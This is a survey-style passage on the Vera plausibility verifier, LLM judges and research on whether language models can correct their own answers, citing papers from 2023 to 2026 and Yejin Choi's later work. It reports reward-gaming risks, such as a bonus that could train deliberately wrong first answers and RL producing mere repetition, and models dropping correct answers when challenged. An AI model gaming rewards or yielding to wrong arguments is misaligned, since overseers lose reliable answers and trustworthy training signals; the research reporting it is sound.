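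Both of those probably appear among the paper's published examples. Vera gave 0.86 to the claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse by a day, and 0.48 to the correction, which calls this impossible. The two are about two weeks apart, because solar eclipses happen at new moon and lunar eclipses at full moon. Vera also gave 0.80 to the claim that one can draw a diagonal in a triangle and 0.28 to its denial.

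If the scores were consistent probabilities, those for a claim and its denial would add up to 1, but the eclipse scores add up to 1.34. Vera scores each sentence separately, and its design doesn't link a sentence's score to that of its negation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is not very robust to negation or paraphrase. It also isn't trained for long text, and it returns a score even for sentences outside its scope. They describe it as a research prototype that is unsuitable for real-world decisions.

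### Vera as a reward

Other researchers soon used Vera to train generators. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023), which Choi co-wrote, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues trained a T5 model with 0.7 billion parameters to write an explanation and then an answer. Vera's score was one of four rewards. The others measured whether the explanation supported the gold answer, whether it avoided repetition, and whether the final answer was right.

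The average Vera score rose from 0.33 to 0.39 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that often require historical facts, and from 0.71 to 0.77 on QuaRel, which asks about relationships such as friction and speed. Vera supplied both the reward and the measurement, so these gains have the same weakness as the toxicity results that used Perspective for both. As an independent check, human raters compared the new explanations with ones from ordinary fine-tuning. On five datasets, most raters preferred only the new explanation for 67% to 83% of the questions. They also found the new explanations more plausible, but training used four rewards, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of this was due to Vera.

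Ramnath and colleagues also tried a different reward, in which Flan-T5 estimated whether an explanation was factually correct. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the trained model wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat. Adding a reward for variety led to explanations that broke off before reaching the point. A plausibility score used alone probably has the same weakness, because an irrelevant truism is plausible.

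### Plausible to whom?

Vera learns from statements labeled "correct" or "incorrect", but a multiple-choice dataset only records which option is best. Palta and colleagues examined this difference using 250 questions from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, a dataset about social situations. Five people rated each answer separately, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). In 22.4% of the questions, the highest-rated answer was not the gold answer, the one the dataset marks as correct. When people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the gold answer in over 87% of cases.

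One question asks how Ash will feel after making up for a failed test by retaking it. "Proud" had the highest average rating, 4.8, but the dataset marks another option as correct. Vera's conversion would therefore label the statement that Ash will feel proud as false. The two datasets supply more than a fifth of the groups in Vera's second training stage, so if their training questions resemble the sample, Vera learned from many plausible statements marked as false.

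People also disagree about what counts as common sense. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people whether they agreed with statements from a pool of 4,407, and whether they thought most others would. Of the 21 people who saw "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. The researchers used the participants' answers to calculate how commonsensical each statement was. When they randomly split the participants in half, the two groups' scores correlated at only 0.60. Agreement was higher for facts and physical descriptions than for opinions and sayings, which supports Vera's narrow scope. Even so, a score of 0.57 from Vera could mean that the model is unsure or that people are divided.

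Larger models did not solve this problem. Nguyen and colleagues ranked 35 language models by how often they agreed with the majority of people and correctly predicted the majority opinion. Over two-thirds scored below the median person. Flan-T5, an earlier model that Vera had been compared with, did about as well as a 2024 version of GPT-4.

Many statements are also plausible to a degree. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, tested how well Vera ranks options such as the likely colours of an object. Their own method, which needs no training on plausibility, compares the embedding of "There is a penguin" with those of "There is a black penguin" and "There is a green penguin", and treats the smaller change in meaning as more plausible. With embeddings from a 7-billion-parameter language model, it ranked answers better than Vera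 on four of five tests, though two of those leads were under one point. Its largest lead was on shapes, where its rank correlation with the correct order was 0.48, compared with Vera's 0.30. But the method only ranks options, so it can't determine whether a single statement is plausible enough to accept.

Arguments can also shift these judgments without adding evidence. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had GPT-4o argue for or against answers to commonsense questions. An argument against the gold answer lowered people's average rating of it by more than a point on the five-point scale, and ratings from OpenAI's models by about 1.7 points. A verifier that reads a generator's reasoning along with its claim may be swayed in the same way. Vera avoids this when it receives only the claim.

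Even if a model can judge what is plausible, it may not use plausibility when it interprets a sentence. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested Turkish sentences like "the bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters", in which either person could have run away. Plausibility strongly guided 86 Turkish speakers towards one reading, but its effect on three open language models was weak or inconsistent. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

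### Later verifiers and judges

Choi's later work includes fact verifiers that, unlike Vera, use documents. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, each paired with a document, and found that 9.1% were ambiguous and 6.7% were mislabelled. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a specialised model with 7 billion parameters, fell from second to fifth of nine verifiers, behind several larger general models that it had appeared to beat or match.

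On the cleaned set, OpenAI's o1 scored 88.7 out of 100 with nine worked examples, and MiniCheck scored 81.2. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. The gap was widest where a verifier had to combine several pieces of information. Seo and colleagues then trained ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter model, on extra examples of this kind, and it reached 83.8. ClearCheck learned from answers and reasoning written by Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 50 times its size. Small verifiers are still useful because they need little enough compute to check large numbers of claims or to supply rewards during training.

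Another approach is to let a cheap model judge only when it is confident. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied this to models that decide which of two answers is better. Their system estimates each judge's confidence and passes uncertain cases to a stronger model. The user sets how often the verdicts should agree with people's, and the system guarantees that rate by leaving some cases unjudged. On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement. The new system guaranteed more than 80% while judging almost 80% of the cases, even with much cheaper models such as Mistral-7B. Because people can be wrong, the guarantee doesn't ensure that a verdict is correct.

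Vera's scores could support a similar rule, such as accepting statements above 0.7, rejecting those below 0.3 and sending the rest to a person or a stronger model. The correct statement about eclipses, which scored 0.48, would then be reviewed, but the false one, which scored 0.86, would still be accepted.

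## Can a model check its own output without outside help?

Vera judges text that other systems write. It would be simpler if a model could check its own answers without a second model or documents. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term *intrinsic self-correction* for a model revising its answer with no outside information about whether it is right.

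To gain from this, a model has to notice its errors, repair them, and leave its right answers alone. Suppose it gets a share a of its first answers right. On review it repairs a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − a) × r − a × s

so review only helps while a is below r / (r + s). A model that repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones gains from review until its first-answer accuracy reaches 80%. Beyond that, the same habits make it worse.

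### Asking a model to review its answer

Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, write feedback on the answer, and answer again after seeing the feedback, for up to two rounds. They compared this with an oracle setting, in which the process stops as soon as the model's answer matches the known correct one. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets and GPT-4 on 200 questions from each. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

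| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Oracle setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Every score fell without gold answers. GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA probably fell so sharply because the wrong options often look relevant to the question. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

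The oracle gains are also less impressive than they look. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so if the oracle flags wrong answers, two different random guesses among the other four would correct half of the errors on average. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

The wording of the request also matters. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain the verdict, two rounds of review brought no benefit, but they lowered its score by only half a point on each test, or one question in 200.

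Huang and colleagues also found two flaws in earlier reports of success. One was comparing results with a single answer without accounting for the extra attempts. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another reached 83.0% on GSM8K after writing nine responses, whereas a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

The other flaw was a weak first prompt. Self-Refine, a popular method from 2023, raised the score on a hard version of CommonGen from 53.0 to 61.1 when Huang and colleagues reran it. But its feedback prompt explained the task better than its first prompt. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

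### Finding errors and fixing them

These experiments don't show which of the abilities was missing. To find out, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects (*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, 2023). For four of the five, at least three people marked the first mistake in each solution. They agreed almost perfectly, so the mistakes were not subtle. A program did most of the marking for the fifth.

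The researchers then asked five models to find the first mistake or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time.

For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its mistake was, and the model rewrote that step and continued from there. Depending on the puzzle, it corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of its right answers wrong. When it rewrote a random step instead, it corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong. Knowing the location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the claim that models "can correct" errors is true only relative to how poorly they find them.

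On shuffled objects, PaLM 2 repaired 44% of wrong answers and spoiled 7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6%, but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. (The spoiling rate is rough because it comes from 45 right answers.)

They also simulated error-finders of different quality. On most of the puzzles, once the error-finder was 60% to 70% accurate, the share of wrong answers PaLM 2 fixed was larger than the share of right answers it spoiled. They also trained a small classifier on four puzzles at a time and tested it on the fifth. It found mistakes better than PaLM 2 did on four of the five puzzles, but its accuracy was at most 38%.

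A model can write a good solution yet fail to recognise a bad one, whereas people usually find checking easier than writing. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Choi, Peter West and colleagues suggested that this happens because a generative model's ability to produce something may not depend on a matching ability to understand it, the way it tends to in people. Their experiments with language and images supported this hypothesis, although the results varied by task. If they are right, fluent answers are poor evidence that a model can check those answers.

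### Training one model to correct itself

Prompting only brings out abilities that a model already has. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train abilities the model lacked, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a set of competition math problems. Before this training, asking the model to look for an error in its solution and rewrite the solution if necessary lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

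Pair-SFT is a reduced, one-model version of Welleck and colleagues' method. It uses the same kind of pairs, each a first answer and a correction, but fine-tunes a single model to write both. It also trains only once, on the first pool of solutions, without exploration. Its second attempts scored only 1.8 points higher than its first.

One reason is that fine-tuning changes the model's first answers, so its errors come to differ from the ones in the pairs. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers, even on new problems, but worse at correcting its own current ones. Welleck and colleagues' separate corrector should have less of this problem, because their generator never changes.

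Programming tests show the same gap. On a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, Pair-SFT raised the repair rate from 47.3% to 59.8%. On HumanEval, where the model had to correct its own programs, its second attempts scored 1.8 points lower than its first.

Pair-SFT also made the model unlikely to change its answers. When Kumar and colleagues added examples of right answers that it should leave alone, the model scored 55.0% on both attempts and didn't correct any wrong answers or make any right ones wrong.

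SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on answers the model writes during training, so the model learns from the errors it currently makes. This alone doesn't prevent the model from being reluctant to change its answers. It can earn full reward either by learning to correct itself or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, and ordinary reinforcement learning led to repetition.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, while a KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

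α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer adds a bonus of 2, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and repeating an answer adds nothing.

In principle the bonus could train the model to get its first answer wrong, because a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 3 in total, compared with 2 for two right answers. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that this happened.

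The next table shows the results on 500 MATH problems. Its last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

SCoRe's second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than its first, correcting 29 wrong answers and spoiling 7 right ones. Spoiled answers fell from 15.8% of all problems to 1.4%. Kumar and colleagues describe the overall improvement as 15.6 points, because the change between attempts went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones, so SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave its answers unchanged.

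A fairer comparison is with a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once, which scored 61.8%. SCoRe scores 2.6 points higher but needs a second attempt. It also beats majority voting when both use the same number of solutions, which debate did not. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting over separate attempts gained 7.4 points, while generating fewer attempts, correcting each one and then voting gained 10.5.

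SCoRe gets no outside help when it answers a new question, so its self-correction is intrinsic in Huang and colleagues' sense. But its training rewards came from gold answers and, for programs, from test cases.

Later work trained models on single steps instead of whole answers. The method in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains a model to prefer correct next steps, then trains it to flag and fix a wrong step instead of building on it. Across seven models, this raised accuracy on MATH and GSM8K by only about a point on average. Qwen3-8B went from 72.9% to 73.5% on MATH. The researchers suggest that newer models gain less because they already correct themselves more often. All seven models learned from the same collection of errors, so the method may share Pair-SFT's weakness.

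### Where review helps newer models

Huang and colleagues got their negative result with models from 2023. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic test with newer models and found that whether self-correction helps depends heavily on the task.

The clearest case is SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which the model sets variables to true or false to make a formula true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. After a review, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 60.7% to 82.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

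On other tasks, the same models changed many more of their right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 35.0% on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, and 34.5% after review. It corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but spoiled 38% of its right ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about a point on expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, even though it spoiled 27% of its right answers.

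Stav and colleagues also had two models rate how easy each BBEH task is to verify. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from review, with a correlation of 0.65. Tasks that were hard to verify and needed little reasoning, such as recommending a film, showed little gain or a loss. A short program could check SAT answers perfectly, but a model has no formula for checking a judgment about what is plausible, so review seems less likely to help with common sense.

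The study doesn't compare review with majority voting at equal cost, so some of the gains may come from having another attempt.

### Reasoning models and their errors

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long working before they answer and often interrupt it with remarks like "Wait". In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model took a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. Ordinary language models did this in under 1% of their attempts at mathematics problems. Reasoning models did it much more often, and in 22% to 35% of these cases they questioned a step although nothing had visibly gone wrong.

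Such doubts are a poor way to detect errors, since only about a quarter of them concerned working that was wrong. A false alarm does little harm if the model rechecks the step and keeps it, so these models can tolerate many more false alarms than a model that rewrites whatever it doubts.

Kim and colleagues also inserted phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" into failed attempts by ordinary models, without pointing out the mistake. This led the models to correct about 15% of them. But this is another oracle setting, because the test used only attempts already known to have failed. It doesn't measure how many right answers the same phrases would turn wrong.

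A model may also recover without writing any correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the working of four models and let them continue. In 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K problems, three R1 models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their working but still gave the right final answer. They openly corrected the error in under 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH problems.

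Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers or ignored the working and solved the problem again. The pattern persisted on newly written problems and when they hid the question. They conclude that the models have a hidden ability to detect errors.

The models rarely showed this ability when the errors were their own. Without planted errors, they silently recovered in at most 1.9% of problems. This is partly because they made few errors, but even among GSM8K problems where the working ended wrong, they recovered only about 5% to 11% of the time. A likely reason is that the planted errors mostly fell in problems the models could already solve, while their own errors came in problems they find hard. The planted-error figures therefore overstate how well these models would catch their own mistakes.

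Keeping a right answer is even harder for a model when someone argues against it. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, had models answer 327 questions and then showed them answers and reasoning from 17 challengers. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer only 53.3% of the time, and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. Both models usually gave way when the challenger was right, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because they also gave way so often when the challenger was wrong.

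Training with SCoRe improved the models' first answers but barely changed how often they abandoned correct ones. Abbasloo and Cheng instead trained a model to answer, argue against its answer, judge that argument and answer again. The reward penalises abandoning a correct answer and rejecting a valid objection equally. Against 11 strong challengers, models trained this way abandoned a smaller share of their correct answers than models given more ordinary training. The average reduction was 25 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36 for Gemma-2. The model writes the objections itself, but the reward still depends on gold answers.

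### Choi on reliability and self-improvement

In *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?*, a July 2024 interview in Quanta Magazine, Choi said that GPT-4 had acquired "a really impressive amount of common sense" but that machines were still "strikingly brittle".

Choi's example was a question about how long 30 items of clothing take to dry in the sun if five items take five hours. ChatGPT answered 30 hours. That mistake later disappeared, but a reworded version brought it back. After another fix, it returned in a version where a shirt takes three hours and trousers take five. A person who understands that clothes dry side by side doesn't need to be taught each wording separately. These are anecdotes about models from 2023 and 2024, but they illustrate why correcting known mistakes may not teach a model to avoid the next one.

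The interviewer, Steven Strogatz, had also asked ChatGPT whether it understands, and it had replied that its understanding was mechanistic. Choi said the reply sounded coached. She argued that companies should disclose the data they use in the later stages of training, which would help people tell a trained phrase from genuine introspection. Kim and colleagues' results give her doubt some support, because 800 training examples were enough to make a model express uncertainty about its reasoning or to stop it from doing so.

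By January 2026, Choi had shifted her focus to better training for small models. The TWIML AI podcast episode *The Evolution of Reasoning in Small Language Models with Yejin Choi* (2026) covers her work on diverse synthetic data, imitation and reinforcement learning. One of the methods rewards a model for "thinking" before it predicts the next word of a text. The actual next word then serves as the right answer, much as the gold answers did for Crystal.

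Choi and Guestrin's company, Noeri, applies the idea of self-improvement to AI systems at work. Jiacheng Liu and Ximing Lu are on its founding team. In Noeri's *The plural of intelligence*, Choi and Guestrin argue for many specialised AIs, owned by the people who know the problems best. They warn that a single superintelligence's blind spots would "become the world's blind spots".

The company promises that "every task, failure and correction becomes a lesson" and that its systems need little labelled data. Choi also told Bloomberg, as Dina reports, that a small AI that came out of the founders' work with Stanford microbiologists and immunologists had beaten GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025. These are the company's and Choi's own claims. Even as Noeri describes it, the process is not intrinsic self-correction, because the systems learn from the results of real work and customers' corrections,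 and customers judge the gains by their own measures.
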